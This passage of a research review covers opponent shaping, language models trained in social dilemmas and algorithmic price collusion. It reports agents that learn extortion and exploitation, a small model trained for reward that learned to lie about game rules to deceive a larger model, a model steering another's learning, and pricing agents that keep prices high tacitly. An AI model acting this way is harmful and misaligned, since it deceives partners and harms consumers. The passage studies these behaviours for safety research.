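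The agent learns this larger game by trial and error, without needing a formula for the opponent's learning rule or differentiating through it. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) uses M-FOS as a case study partly because someone trying to manipulate a learning system would often lack access to its training code. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, M-FOS received the opponent's exact policy after every update. It had to rely on observed behaviour only in the Coin Game.

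| Pairing | First agent's score | Second agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner and naive learner | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| LOLA and naive learner | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| LOLA and LOLA | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| M-FOS and naive learner | 1.49 | −0.14 |
| M-FOS and LOLA | 1.27 | −0.09 |
| M-FOS and M-FOS | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Against M-FOS, the naive learner did worse than it would have by always defecting. Since cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, the two scores imply that the naive learner cooperated about 95 per cent of the time and M-FOS only about 40 per cent. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner had become cooperative, then alternated between an extortionate policy and plain defection, switching back before the learner had finished adapting. Lu and colleagues also tested an opponent that saw each M-FOS policy in advance and played a best response to it,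 so that M-FOS couldn't exploit slow learning. M-FOS then settled on something close to Press and Dyson's extortion, which nobody had programmed into it, and earned 1.29.

The result against LOLA depends on the training method. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with both proximal policy optimisation and a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best of many random variations, and reported the better of the two scores. M-FOS learned to exploit LOLA when trained with the genetic algorithm, but with proximal policy optimisation M-FOS and LOLA cooperated and earned 0.97 and 0.98. As with the attacks on KataGo, one attacker's failure was little evidence of how exploitable the target was.

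Two M-FOS agents learned to cooperate, largely by playing tit-for-tat, but only with a special training schedule. Two agents that shape each other are again independent learners, now at the meta-level, and the outcome of such training depends heavily on its starting point. Lu and colleagues therefore first paired each agent only with naive learners, then gradually replaced these with other M-FOS agents. The agents first learned to exploit naive learners and later learned to cooperate with each other. The same method led to exploitation or reciprocity depending on the partner, a contrast that *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) also draws. Later methods, including Advantage Alignment and ShapeLLM, have brought opponent shaping to language models.

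### Cooperation without a model of the opponent's learning

LOLA assumes a particular learning rule, and M-FOS needs a strict division between an opponent that updates often and a shaper that updates slowly. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents need neither the assumption nor the division if they train with a varied enough set of partners.

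Their agents are small recurrent networks that remember everything that has happened in the current 100-round game. Each agent plays half of its training games against another learning agent and half against a fixed policy of the five-number kind, with each probability drawn at random between 0 and 1. The agent is not told which kind of opponent it has, so it must work this out from the opponent's moves.

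Weis and colleagues trained agents with either advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard policy-gradient method, or a new method called predictive policy improvement (PPI). PPI trains a network to predict the next action, observation and reward. Before each move, the agent uses this network to simulate 15 rounds ahead and estimate the value of each action. It then adjusts its action probabilities as piKL did in Diplomacy, except that the reference policy is the network's prediction of the agent's own action. Each adjustment is small, but the network then trains on the resulting games, so the changes accumulate over 30 phases.

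Averaged over ten runs, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other under both methods. This is surprising because A2C is a form of independent learning, which usually ends in defection. To explain the result, Weis and colleagues reproduced the process in separate stages.

The researchers first trained an agent only against random fixed policies. Some of these policies reward cooperation but most don't, so no single strategy is best against all of them. The agent learned to identify its opponent during a game and switch to a best response without changing its network's parameters. This kind of adaptation is called in-context learning. Within a single game, the agent behaves much like a naive learner but adapts faster.

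The researchers then froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, using the way the frozen agent adapted to draw it into cooperating on unfair terms. The PPI extortioner earned about 0.9 per round and the A2C one about 1.25, compared with 1 for mutual cooperation.

Finally, two extortioners trained against each other. Press and Dyson's fixed extortioners would have defected forever, but these agents could still adapt, during a game and between games. An agent facing extortion earns more by cooperating more, so each pushed the other towards cooperation. Cooperation rose during each game, and the parameter updates then reinforced it. In the mixed training, the stages overlapped. Partway through, agents still tried to extort each other at the start of a game but became more cooperative later in it.

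The payoffs explain why mutual extortion is unstable, but not why it should end fairly. In the Press and Dyson example, two deadlocked extortioners earn 1 each, and either could raise its payoff to 1.91 by giving in. If only one gives in, the other keeps extorting it. If both give in at about the same rate, they can reach mutual cooperation and earn 3 each. Agents with the same training method and similar starting points are likely to give in at similar rates, but agents from different developers might not.

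### Two ways to bring back defection

Weis and colleagues tested their explanation by removing parts of the training. In one variant, agents trained only with other learning agents, and they ended in mutual defection under both PPI and A2C. Without random policies to play against, the agents had no need to identify opponents and adapt to them, so an extortioner had no adaptation to exploit. The A2C version is the cleaner test because it changed only the opponents. For PPI, the researchers also changed the network's pretraining data, replacing 200,000 games between random policies with random sequences of moves.

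In the other variant, agents still faced random policies as well as other learners, but at the start of each game an agent received either its opponent's exact probabilities or a signal that the opponent was another learner. These agents also ended in mutual defection. An agent with this information can store a separate response for each kind of opponent and defect against learners. Because it doesn't have to adapt to a learner during the game, the learner can't shape its behavior.

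This is strong evidence that adaptation within the game matters, because the two variants remove the need for it in different ways and have the same result. The second result is also surprising from a safety perspective, because telling agents more about their partners made them less cooperative, at least when the label was given from the start of training. This doesn't show that identifying other agents is harmful in general, since the label "another learner" gives no information about whether that learner reciprocates.

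### How far the result might extend

Weis and colleagues conclude that ordinary reinforcement learning with varied partners is a scalable path to cooperation. They reason that large language models already adapt in context and train on diverse data. Their evidence, however, comes from networks with a 128-unit memory in a two-player game with two actions.

Every game lasted exactly 100 rounds, which might matter more for capable agents. In theory, a known last round rules out cooperation. Weis and colleagues chose a fixed length for convenience and think 100 rounds is enough for their small networks to behave as if the game had no end. A larger network might learn to count the rounds. If it began defecting near the end, its partners would have a reason to defect slightly earlier.

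The result also depends heavily on the choice of opponents. Uniformly random policies are easy to generate in a game where five numbers describe a policy, but negotiation and trade have no obvious equivalent. The experiment used only one mix, half random policies and half learners, so it doesn't show how much variety is needed or whether a more realistic population would have the same effect. If most fixed opponents simply defected, for example, an agent might learn to defect without first testing its partner.

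Cooperation was also less stable in some tests than in others. When A2C extortioners trained only against each other, they first moved towards cooperation, but in some of the five runs they later fell back to defection. Weis and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. The A2C extortioners had also earned more from their frozen victim than they would have from mutual cooperation, so they may have had less to gain from a fair outcome. The theory behind PPI guarantees that training has at least one stable point, where no small change would improve an agent's predictions of the games it helps to produce. It doesn't guarantee cooperation, because two agents that always defect and expect defection can also predict each other perfectly.

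A more serious safety concern is that the agents learn to cooperate by first learning to exploit. An agent moves away from mutual defection because it discovers that it can exploit a partner that adapts, and it becomes fair because its partner can exploit it in return. M-FOS similarly went from exploiting naive learners to cooperating with its equals. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024), on which Weis and colleagues build, reports both behaviours in the same agents. After training in a mixed group, they cooperated with other learning-aware agents and extorted naive learners, without being told which was which.

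An agent trained this way might therefore treat its equals well but take advantage of any partner that adapts without resisting, which could include a simpler program or, as the laboratory experiments suggest, a person. High cooperation between two copies of the agent wouldn't reveal this. A direct test would freeze the fully trained agent, pair it with partners that learn from their rewards but never try to extort, and compare how the two sides share the gains. A second test would train a new attacker against the frozen agent, as researchers did with KataGo, to see whether an agent that resists extortion by its training partners also resists an unfamiliar opponent.

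## Language models trained in social dilemmas

Language models start with some habit of cooperating, because they learn from human writing and developers then train them to be helpful, whereas small networks that learn the repeated prisoner's dilemma start from random play. If that habit persists through reinforcement learning, independent learning might do less damage among language models than among small networks.

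Two 2025 studies of public goods games suggest that reasoning can make language models less cooperative. In these games, each player can pay into a fund that benefits the whole group, and each does best if only the others pay. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, OpenAI's GPT-4o played a single round in groups of four, and its cooperation dropped sharply when it reasoned step by step first. *Corrupted by Reasoning* compared several models and found that ordinary models almost never free-rode, while models built for reasoning free-rode much more often. Neither result isolates the effect of reinforcement learning, because GPT-4o's weights did not change between conditions and reasoning models differ from ordinary ones in several ways. A direct test requires training a model in a social dilemma and comparing its behaviour before and after.

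### Three games

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, ran this test on three two-player games of ten rounds each. The first is the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs from the introduction. Language models have probably been trained on a lot of text about this game, so the researchers left out its name and called the actions A and B.

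In Split No-Comm, two agents divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 to each agent, and the agents value at least one kind differently. Both can see all the values. Each agent states how much it wants of each kind, and if together they ask for more of a kind than there is, they share that kind in proportion to their requests. Two agents that leave each item to whoever values it more, and split the rest equally, average 127.5 points each per round. Two that always ask for everything average 82.5 each. A greedy agent paired with a cooperative one gets 141.7, and its partner gets 68.3.

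Trust-and-Split adds conversation and private information. Each player secretly holds rock, paper or scissors, and the two hands always differ. The players divide ten coins, each worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other, so they have to talk to find out who should get the coins. Each sends one message, and then both state their demands at the same time. They see each other's hands and demands before the next round, so each can tell whether the other lied about their hand.

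If both players are honest and leave all ten coins to the one with the winning hand, they average 50 points each. If both always demand all ten coins, each gets five, which are worth 50 points with a winning hand and 5 with a losing one, for an average of 27.5. A player who demands everything with a losing hand gets five coins worth 1 point each, which would have been worth 10 each to the other player. Averaged over both hands, the greedy player gains only 2.5 points per round, while the other player loses 25.

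### Training towards greed

Piche and colleagues trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Each model played against itself, and each side maximised only its own reward. The researchers used a version of GRPO, a training method that compares attempts at the same prompt. In a conversation of several rounds, the prompts soon differ, because each one includes everything that has happened so far. The researchers therefore compared whole games that started from the same random seed, so that the agents faced the same hands or item values in each game and any difference in score came from their choices.

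Every model ended up at the greedy payoff in every game, so the cooperative habits only delayed defection. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models started above that payoff and gradually fell to it. In the other two games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy play before falling to the same level, while Llama and Gemma started low and moved straight to the greedy payoff.

The rules allowed a better outcome, because the discount factor in the prisoner's dilemma was 0.9, well above the 2/3 needed for two tit-for-tat players to be in equilibrium. A fixed number of rounds can undermine cooperation in theory, but the researchers say games of random length gave the same results.

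In Trust-and-Split, the greedy agents stopped cooperating but still told each other their hands truthfully before both demanding all the coins. Lying would have gained them nothing, because the other player was going to demand everything anyway.

One possible remedy is to reward each agent for the two players' combined score. Agents trained this way averaged 49.9 points with each other in Trust-and-Split, almost the maximum. But against greedy agents they earned only 17.5, while the greedy agents earned 50.6. They had learned to cooperate with everyone, including partners that took advantage of them.

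### A small model that misled a larger one

Piche and colleagues also trained a greedy agent, Qwen2.5-7B, to play Trust-and-Split against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model from OpenAI. They kept GPT-OSS frozen and set it to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, Qwen's reward began to pull ahead, and it kept rising as GPT-OSS's fell.

Qwen had learned to lie about the rules. For example, when it held scissors and GPT-OSS held rock, it claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get more coins. GPT-OSS accepted the claim. In the conversation the researchers examined, GPT-OSS spent its limited reasoning on arithmetic and did not consider whether Qwen might be deceiving it.

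A successful lie can hurt the victim far more than it helps the liar. A player with a losing hand can get five coins by demanding all ten. If it lies and the other player believes it and asks for nothing, the liar gets all ten coins, gaining 5 points while the victim loses 50. Qwen may have lied to GPT-OSS but not to its own greedy copies because GPT-OSS was willing to give up coins to a player who valued them more, so a false claim could change what it asked for.

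A single run against another OpenAI model, GPT-5 nano at low reasoning effort, produced the same pattern after about 150 steps. As with the attacks on KataGo, a weaker system found a flaw by training against a frozen target. The flaw may be shallow, however, because anyone who knows rock-paper-scissors can check the claim, and Piche and colleagues do not report whether it still deceived GPT-OSS at higher reasoning effort. The experiment is better evidence about the learner, which was trained only for reward and learned to deceive without being asked to, once it had a partner that deception worked on.

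### Returning good and bad treatment

To get cooperation without this weakness, Piche and colleagues used Advantage Alignment, a form of opponent shaping that Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues introduced in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024). LOLA is also a form of opponent shaping, but its computation grows with the square of the number of parameters, so it can't be used on a model with billions of parameters. Advantage Alignment changes only the number that multiplies the policy gradient.

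In ordinary training that number is the advantage, A, which measures how much better things went after an action than the agent expected. For agent 1 in round t, Advantage Alignment replaces A¹ₜ with

A¹ₜ + βγ · A²ₜ · Σ γ^(t−k) A¹ₖ

where the sum covers all earlier rounds k. The first term is the ordinary advantage. A²ₜ is the other player's advantage in the current round, so it reflects whether agent 1's action helped or hurt that player. The sum adds up agent 1's own past advantages, with recent rounds counting most, and so measures how well the game has gone for it. The constant β sets the strength of the whole addition, and β = 0 gives independent learning again.

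Duque and colleagues derive the formula from two assumptions: the other player tries to maximise its own return, and the higher the return it expects from an action, the more often it chooses that action. Agent 1 can therefore encourage a move by responding in ways that increase the other player's return. If the other player's move in round k was good for agent 1, A¹ₖ is positive, and agent 1 should follow it with actions that benefit the other player, for which A²ₜ is also positive. If the move was bad for agent 1, A¹ₖ is negative, and agent 1 should respond with actions for which A²ₜ is also negative. In both cases the product is positive, so training makes agent 1's response more likely.

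Piche and colleagues used β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9 for the prisoner's dilemma. With these values, suppose that agent 1 had an advantage of 1 in each of the first two rounds. In round three, the discounted sum of those advantages is 0.81 + 0.9 = 1.71, and multiplying it by βγ = 0.45 gives 0.77. If cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for agent 1 and 2 for the other player, its new score is −1 + 0.77 × 2 = 0.54, so training reinforces it even though its advantage for agent 1 is negative. If the first two advantages had been −1 each, the score would be −1 − 1.54 = −2.54. The table also shows the scores for defecting, with advantages of 1 for agent 1 and −2 for the other player.

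| | Score for cooperating | Score for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −1 | 1 |
| Advantage Alignment, after two good rounds | 0.54 | −0.54 |
| Advantage Alignment, after two bad rounds | −2.54 | 2.54 |

An agent that follows these scores cooperates after good treatment and defects after bad treatment, much like tit-for-tat. Duque and colleagues found this behaviour in small recurrent networks trained on the prisoner's dilemma. They also proved that the extra term does not move agents away from a Nash equilibrium. Mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium, so if two agents have fully settled on it, the method does not move them away from it.

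When the strength β is low, agents behave like independent learners and tend to become greedy. Piche and colleagues found that with a high value, agents could increase the extra term by doing badly themselves, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. For each game, they used the smallest value that reliably moved agents away from greedy play, which was between 0.5 and 2. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version of the formula for more than two players, with one product for each of the other players.

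### Copies, greedy agents and generous ones

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with Advantage Alignment in eight separate runs per game. In about half of the training games, the partner was an older version of the agent, so that the agent did not adapt only to its latest version. In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents cooperated with copies of themselves and with an agent that always cooperated. Against an agent that always defected, they lost only the first round. The table shows average points per round in the other two games, with the first agent's score first.

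| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy and greedy | 82.5, 82.5 | 27.5, 27.5 |
| Always cooperative and greedy | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and its copy | 109.8, 109.8 | 41.6, 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment and always cooperative | 134.0, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |

Against greedy agents, the trained agents earned almost as much as a greedy agent would have in their place. They were less fair to partners that never retaliate. In Split No-Comm, they took 134.0 points and left these partners 102.7.

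The averages with copies combine successful and failed runs. In each splitting game, two of the eight runs ended in greedy play, so the other six must have averaged about 119 points in Split No-Comm and 46 in Trust-and-Split. The failed runs also began to ignore the required answer format. When the researchers applied the same settings to another model, Olmo 3 7B, all three runs ended up producing malformed text, so the positive results come from a single model family.

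Each agent in these tests also played only with a copy from its own training run. Cross-play, which would pair agents from different runs among the eight, would be a useful check, as it was in Hanabi.

Further tests, with three runs each, show that the extra term was necessary. Every run without it became greedy, even though the agents still met older versions of themselves. Agents that had the extra term but did not meet older versions became greedy in Split No-Comm, though not in the other two games. An untrained model could play something like tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma when prompted to, but similar prompts did not produce robust cooperation in the other games, where a model has to work out which demands count as defection.

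### An attack on the trained agent

Piche and colleagues then froze the Advantage Alignment agents and trained new agents against them with GRPO, the method whose agents had learned to lie about scissors. On average over eight runs, the new agents failed to exploit the frozen ones and learned to cooperate, because cooperation is the best response to an agent that plays greedily against greedy opponents.

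That is stronger evidence than a match against fixed greedy agents, because the attacker could search for a weakness. But it was only one kind of attacker, and another might succeed, as M-FOS did against LOLA after a change of training algorithm. Piche and colleagues do not claim a worst-case guarantee, and they note that one is hard even to define in mixed-motive games.

The training program also needs the other player's rewards to calculate A², and rivals might not share them. A developer who trains copies of an agent in a simulated game already has these rewards, but two companies that trained their agents against each other would have to exchange them. After training, the agent needs only its own observations.

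Weis and colleagues' small networks learned to cooperate without this information because their training partners included random policies. In Piche and colleagues' test without the extra term, the older versions added some variety, but they all came from the same run and were probably much more alike than random policies. It is still unclear whether a wider range of partners would be enough to make language models cooperate.

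### Steering another model's learning

While Advantage Alignment tries to produce agents that cooperate with their equals, *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) examines how far one language model can steer another that is still learning. Its method, ShapeLLM, adapts the idea behind M-FOS. An ordinary learner updates its weights after every 20-round game, while the shaper updates only after five games, using the total reward from all five. The shaper's prompt includes a count of how often each outcome has occurred so far, which lets it follow the learner's changes.

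Both players were copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and each answered with a single token. In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting against a cooperator earns 4 points instead of the usual 5. In matching pennies, the shaper wins if the two choices match. The table shows average points per round after training.

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Learner it steers |
|---|---|---|---|
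| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |

The scores in the prisoner's dilemma mean that the learner cooperated while the shaper defected in at least 96 per cent of rounds. Extortion could not achieve this against a player that responds well, because the learner could have scored 1 per round by always defecting. The shaper cooperated just often enough to keep the learner cooperating, then gradually stopped. It did equally well against learners that initially cooperated only about a quarter of the time. The final state is not an equilibrium, and with further training a learner might eventually discover that it scores more by defecting.

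The matching pennies result is more striking, because the learner could have protected itself completely by choosing heads or tails at random with equal probability. Two ordinary learners stayed close to that policy, but the shaper made the learner predictable and won almost every round.

Extra information alone did not explain the shaper's advantage. When Garcia Segura and colleagues gave an ordinary learner a running count of outcomes within each game, it still ended up in mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma, and its payoff in matching pennies was near zero. The count reset after each game and the learner kept the usual update schedule, so this control does not separate the effect of the shaper's longer memory from that of its slower updates.

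The same method can help both players. In the stag hunt, two players earn 4 each if both hunt a stag and 1 each if both hunt hares, and a player who hunts a stag alone gets nothing. Ordinary learners usually settled on hares and averaged 1.30. With a shaper, both players averaged 3.96. The shaper helped the other player just by pursuing its own reward, because it also earned the most when both hunted stags.

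In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the researchers had to change the shaper's incentives, raising its payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6, above the 4 it could earn by exploiting its partner. The shaper then averaged 5.88 and the learner 2.86, close to the 6 and 3 they would get if both always cooperated. The researchers also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs, but then the equilibrium was for the shaper to cooperate and the learner to defect. Piche and colleagues' agents with combined rewards had the same problem.

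These experiments used a very small model and games with two actions, and the players could not talk to each other. They also required a target that keeps updating its weights based on its games with the shaper. A company would meet this condition if it trained its model on interactions with other companies' agents, and one of those agents could then try to shape the model without access to its code or weights.

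### Penalties for harmful strategies

Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization (SEPO) instead adds penalties to the reward. Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026), in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, define the objective as

J = u − λₑ·e − λ_c·c − λₓ·x

Here u is the agent's average payoff, and e measures how much hostile opponents gain against it. The term c measures how readily the agent colludes with a partner, for example by keeping bids low in an auction, and x measures wider harms such as failed negotiations. The λ weights set the size of each penalty.

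Penalties for exploitable policies are easy to get wrong with GRPO, because a penalty that is the same for every attempt in a group has no effect on learning, however large it is. Suppose two attempts earn 3 and 1. GRPO subtracts their average, 2, which leaves scores of 1 and −1. If both attempts also lose 2 points because the policy is exploitable, they earn 1 and −1, their average is 0, and the scores are still 1 and −1.

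Arumugam and colleagues recognise this problem and say that they estimate exploitability separately for each attempt. But their published algorithm computes one penalty per training opponent, subtracts it from every attempt and then subtracts the average for each round, so the penalty cancels again. Separate estimates from other games would not help either, because the differences between them would be unrelated to the moves that the update reinforces and would only add noise. The penalty has to apply to the moves the agent made against the hostile opponent for the agent to learn anything from it.

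The SEPO experiments used two models with about 4 billion parameters, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen 3.5-4B. Each model was first trained to imitate scripted strategies and then trained with SEPO. The table shows how much the hostile opponents gained against the original model, the model after imitation, and the model after SEPO, at the best saved version. Lower numbers are better, and the scales differ between games.

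| Game | Gemma 4 | Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.70 → 0.83 → 0.70 | 5.00 → 3.13 → 1.25 |
| Auction | 0.15 → 0.00 → 0.02 | 0.04 → 0.25 → 0.13 |
| Negotiation over one sum | 0.00 → 3.00 → 2.00 | 1.50 → 2.00 → 0.00 |
| Negotiation over three items | 0.06 → 6.03 → 0.14 | 0.78 → 1.72 → 2.03 |
| Kuhn poker | 0.21 → 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.71 → 0.35 → 0.00 |

Imitation made the models easier to exploit in six of the ten cases, which Arumugam and colleagues attribute to the models learning to be too accommodating from cooperative examples. After SEPO, the score was better than the original model's in five cases and worse in four. The main negotiation results show each model on the version of the game that suited it better, and the less favourable pairings appear only in an appendix. The researchers also didn't compare SEPO with training on payoffs alone after imitation, so even the improvements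 can't be credited to the penalties, especially if the penalties cancelled out. They didn't report a separate score for collusion.

The term e covers at most two fixed opponents per game, so, as Arumugam and colleagues acknowledge, it is not exploitability in the usual sense, which is measured against the best possible opponent. In Kuhn poker, one opponent always bets and the other plays close to equilibrium. Calling every bet with a queen works well against the first, but would lose to an opponent who bets only with a king. The near-equilibrium opponent does not adapt to punish mistakes, so it might not reveal this one. Qwen's score also rose from 0 to 0.85 by the end of training, which was worse than the original model's score. Calculating the exact exploitability of each saved version, which is feasible in Kuhn poker, would show how much the tests against two fixed opponents had missed.

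## Pricing and trading agents that keep prices high

Cooperation is usually welcome in a social dilemma, but not when competing sellers cooperate to keep prices high. Tran and Yu (2026) point out in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* that competition law targets agreements between people. It may therefore not cover tacit collusion, in which pricing programs settle on high prices without any agreement.

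### A market with two firms

Most of the research uses one simple market. Two firms sell similar products, and each product costs $1 to make. In every period both firms set a price at the same time, and afterwards each sees what the other charged. If the prices are p₁ and p₂, the first firm's share of the customers is

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

and its profit is (p₁ − 1)q₁. The 1 at the end stands for customers who buy nothing. A firm that cuts its price takes customers from its rival gradually, so the dearer firm still sells something.

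If each firm sets its most profitable price given the other's price, both charge $1.473, the competitive price, and earn 0.223 per period. This is the Nash equilibrium of a single period. An owner of both firms would charge $1.925, the monopoly price, and earn 0.3375 from each. But if one firm charges $1.925, the other can cut its price to $1.66 and earn 0.412, which leaves the first firm with 0.200. Each firm is therefore tempted to undercut the other, much as players are tempted to defect in the prisoner's dilemma.

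A grim trigger can again support cooperation. If each firm responds to any price cut by charging the competitive price forever, the monopoly price is an equilibrium whenever the discount factor is above about 0.39. Without that threat, each firm would earn more by undercutting.

### Q-learners that answer price cuts

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), the economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari and colleagues let two Q-learning programs set the prices. A Q-learner keeps a table of estimates, one for each action in each situation, of the total future reward. In this game the situation s is the pair of prices from the previous period. With 15 possible prices, the table has 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. After the program charges a price p and earns a profit π, it changes one entry:

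Q(s, p) ← 0.85 · Q(s, p) + 0.15 · [π + 0.95 · max Q(s′, p′)]

Here s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is over the next price p′. The estimate moves 15 per cent of the way towards the sum of the profit just earned and the discounted value of the best next price.

This rule can teach a program not to undercut. If both firms always charge the monopoly price, each earns 0.3375 per period, which is worth 0.3375/(1 − 0.95) = 6.75 in total at a discount factor of 0.95. Cutting the price to $1.66 earns 0.412 immediately. But if the other program's reaction reduces the value of the first program's later profits to 6.5, the cut is worth only 0.412 + 0.95 × 6.5 = 6.59. This is less than 6.75, so the program learns not to cut its price.

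Calvano and colleagues found that pricing programs trained by reinforcement learning learned to charge more than the competitive price. To find out why, they forced one program to cut its price for a single period, and the other then cut its price too. Tran and Yu repeated the experiment with 100 pairs of programs, each trained for 2.5 million periods. The pairs earned 86 per cent of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring. When one program was forced to cut its price, the other cut its own by 1.3 times as much in the next period, and the first program lost money by cutting.

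Economists still dispute how to interpret this reaction. Epivent and Lambin (2024) found that Q-learners also start price wars after a rival raises its price, and Tran and Yu saw the same in their own runs. A cartel has no reason to punish a member for charging more, so the programs seem to react to any departure from the prices they have settled on. But the reaction makes undercutting unprofitable. It also disappeared in programs that learned only from current profit, so it depends on giving weight to future profit.

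A firm could hardly train such a program in its own market, because 2.5 million periods would take 285 years at one price change per hour.

### Language models that worry about price wars

Language models can set prices without any training on the market. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer, first released in 2024) tested this with OpenAI's GPT-4. Two copies of the model played the two-firm game for 300 periods. In each period, each copy read the last 100 periods of prices and its own notes from the previous period, then updated the notes and set a price. The copies could not talk to each other, and their instructions never mentioned collusion. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes this experiment and repeats it with a newer model.

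Fish and colleagues compared two sets of instructions, with 21 runs of each. Both told the model to maximise long-run profit. One warned against actions that undermine profitability, while the other encouraged exploration and mentioned that undercutting the competitor can increase sales. Prices ended above the competitive level with both, but the warning led to much higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price. A firm could therefore raise prices with instructions that look harmless.

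To explain the high prices, Fish and colleagues searched the models' notes and found many passages expressing concern about price wars. They then returned some finished runs to an earlier point, replaced a model's notes with text about avoiding a price war, and had it set the price again. The new price was significantly higher. This is good evidence that the concern expressed in the notes raises prices, but it doesn't show that the other firm would respond to a price cut.

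To test whether the agents punished price cuts, Fish and colleagues measured whether each firm's price followed its rival's previous price, and it did. Tran and Yu object that prices also move together without punishment. In this market, the best response for a firm that cares only about current profit is to lower its price by roughly 0.4 for every 1 that its rival cuts. Tran and Yu told gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, to ignore future profit, which removes any reason to punish. The link between its price and its rival's previous price was still 0.21, twice what Fish and colleagues reported for GPT-4.

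### High prices without a cartel

High prices can also come from an agent's mistakes about its market. Two copies of the language model Qwen3-8B, given Tran and Yu's instructions but no further training, charged well above the price a monopoly or cartel would set. They earned 11 per cent less than firms competing with each other would have.

Pricing agents can also make errors when the currency changes. If a shop switches to a weaker currency and every price and cost becomes ten times as large, both the competitive and collusive equilibrium prices rise tenfold. In the original currency, two copies of Microsoft's Phi-4 charged a price 85 per cent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. When prices and costs were scaled up tenfold, they charged slightly less than the competitive price. A regulator who saw only the first market would have suspected a cartel, but the agents' pricing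 evidently depended on the size of the numbers.

The remedy depends on why prices are high. A better model or a different prompt may correct a misjudgement, but firms that punish each other's price cuts will keep prices high even if both understand the market perfectly.

### Forcing a price cut in a copied market

Tran and Yu therefore test directly for punishment. They copy a running market, including both agents' price histories and notes, and force one agent in the copy to cut its price for one period. If both firms charge $1.81, for example, the agent must charge $1.63, a cut of 10 per cent. Both markets then continue, and the researchers compare the other firm's prices in the two. If it charges $1.63 in the copy and $1.81 in the original, it has matched the cut in full, which counts as a response of 1.

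Language models pick their words partly at random, so two runs of the same market would differ even without a forced cut. Tran and Yu give both markets the same random seeds so that the agents' answers match until the cut changes what they read. In a trial without a forced cut, 94 to 98 per cent of answers were identical when they ran the model themselves, but only 23 to 45 per cent were identical through OpenAI's online service, where seeds work only approximately. This makes the measurements noisier but doesn't bias them.

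A response to a price cut counts as punishment if it is larger than a best response would be and leaves the cut unprofitable. At $1.81, a best response would be to lower the price by about 43% of the cut. If one firm cuts its price to $1.63 while the other stays at $1.81, it gains 0.18 of a period's competitive profit. If the other firm then charges $1.63 for one period after the first has returned to $1.81, the first loses 0.44, or 0.42 after discounting. The net loss is 0.24, so matching the cut once is enough to deter it.

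The test does detect agents that punish price cuts. When Tran and Yu told Qwen3-8B to hold the monopoly price and respond to cuts by charging the competitive price, its measured response was 1.72, and the cut lost more than two periods' worth of competitive profit. The test could miss an agent that punishes only repeated cuts. It also requires a market that can be copied, so a regulator would need access to the agents, or a firm's permission to run them in a simulated market.

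### What small models learn from their training rivals

Tran and Yu then used reinforcement learning, mostly GRPO, to train Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, in games of 16 periods. Before training, it typically charged $8.60 and earned 13 per cent of the competitive profit. They trained it against different rivals, then paired each trained model with a copy of itself and forced a 10 per cent price cut. The table shows the first run of each kind, with profits and gains again in units of one period's competitive profit.

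| Trained against | Price with its copy | Profit | Other firm's response | Gain from the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itself | $1.50 | 1.05 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| Tit-for-tat | $2.00 | 1.50 | 0.00 | +0.39 |
| A rival that cheats | $2.00 | 1.49 | 1.00 | −0.18 |

In self-play, the model learned to charge its cost plus 50 cents whatever its rival did. This is close to the competitive price, so cutting the price loses money even though the rival doesn't respond. When the researchers multiplied all costs and prices by ten, the model still added 50 cents, while a competitive firm would have added $4.73, and its profit fell to about a tenth of the competitive level.

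Tit-for-tat in this game charges whatever the model charged in the previous period. Undercutting it raises the model's profit for one period, but tit-for-tat then matches the cut, so the model learned to keep its price high. Tit-for-tat never cuts first, so the model never learned how to respond to a price cut. When two copies of the trained model were paired, each charged twice its cost. Either could have earned more by undercutting, because the other would not have reacted. All three training runs ended this way.

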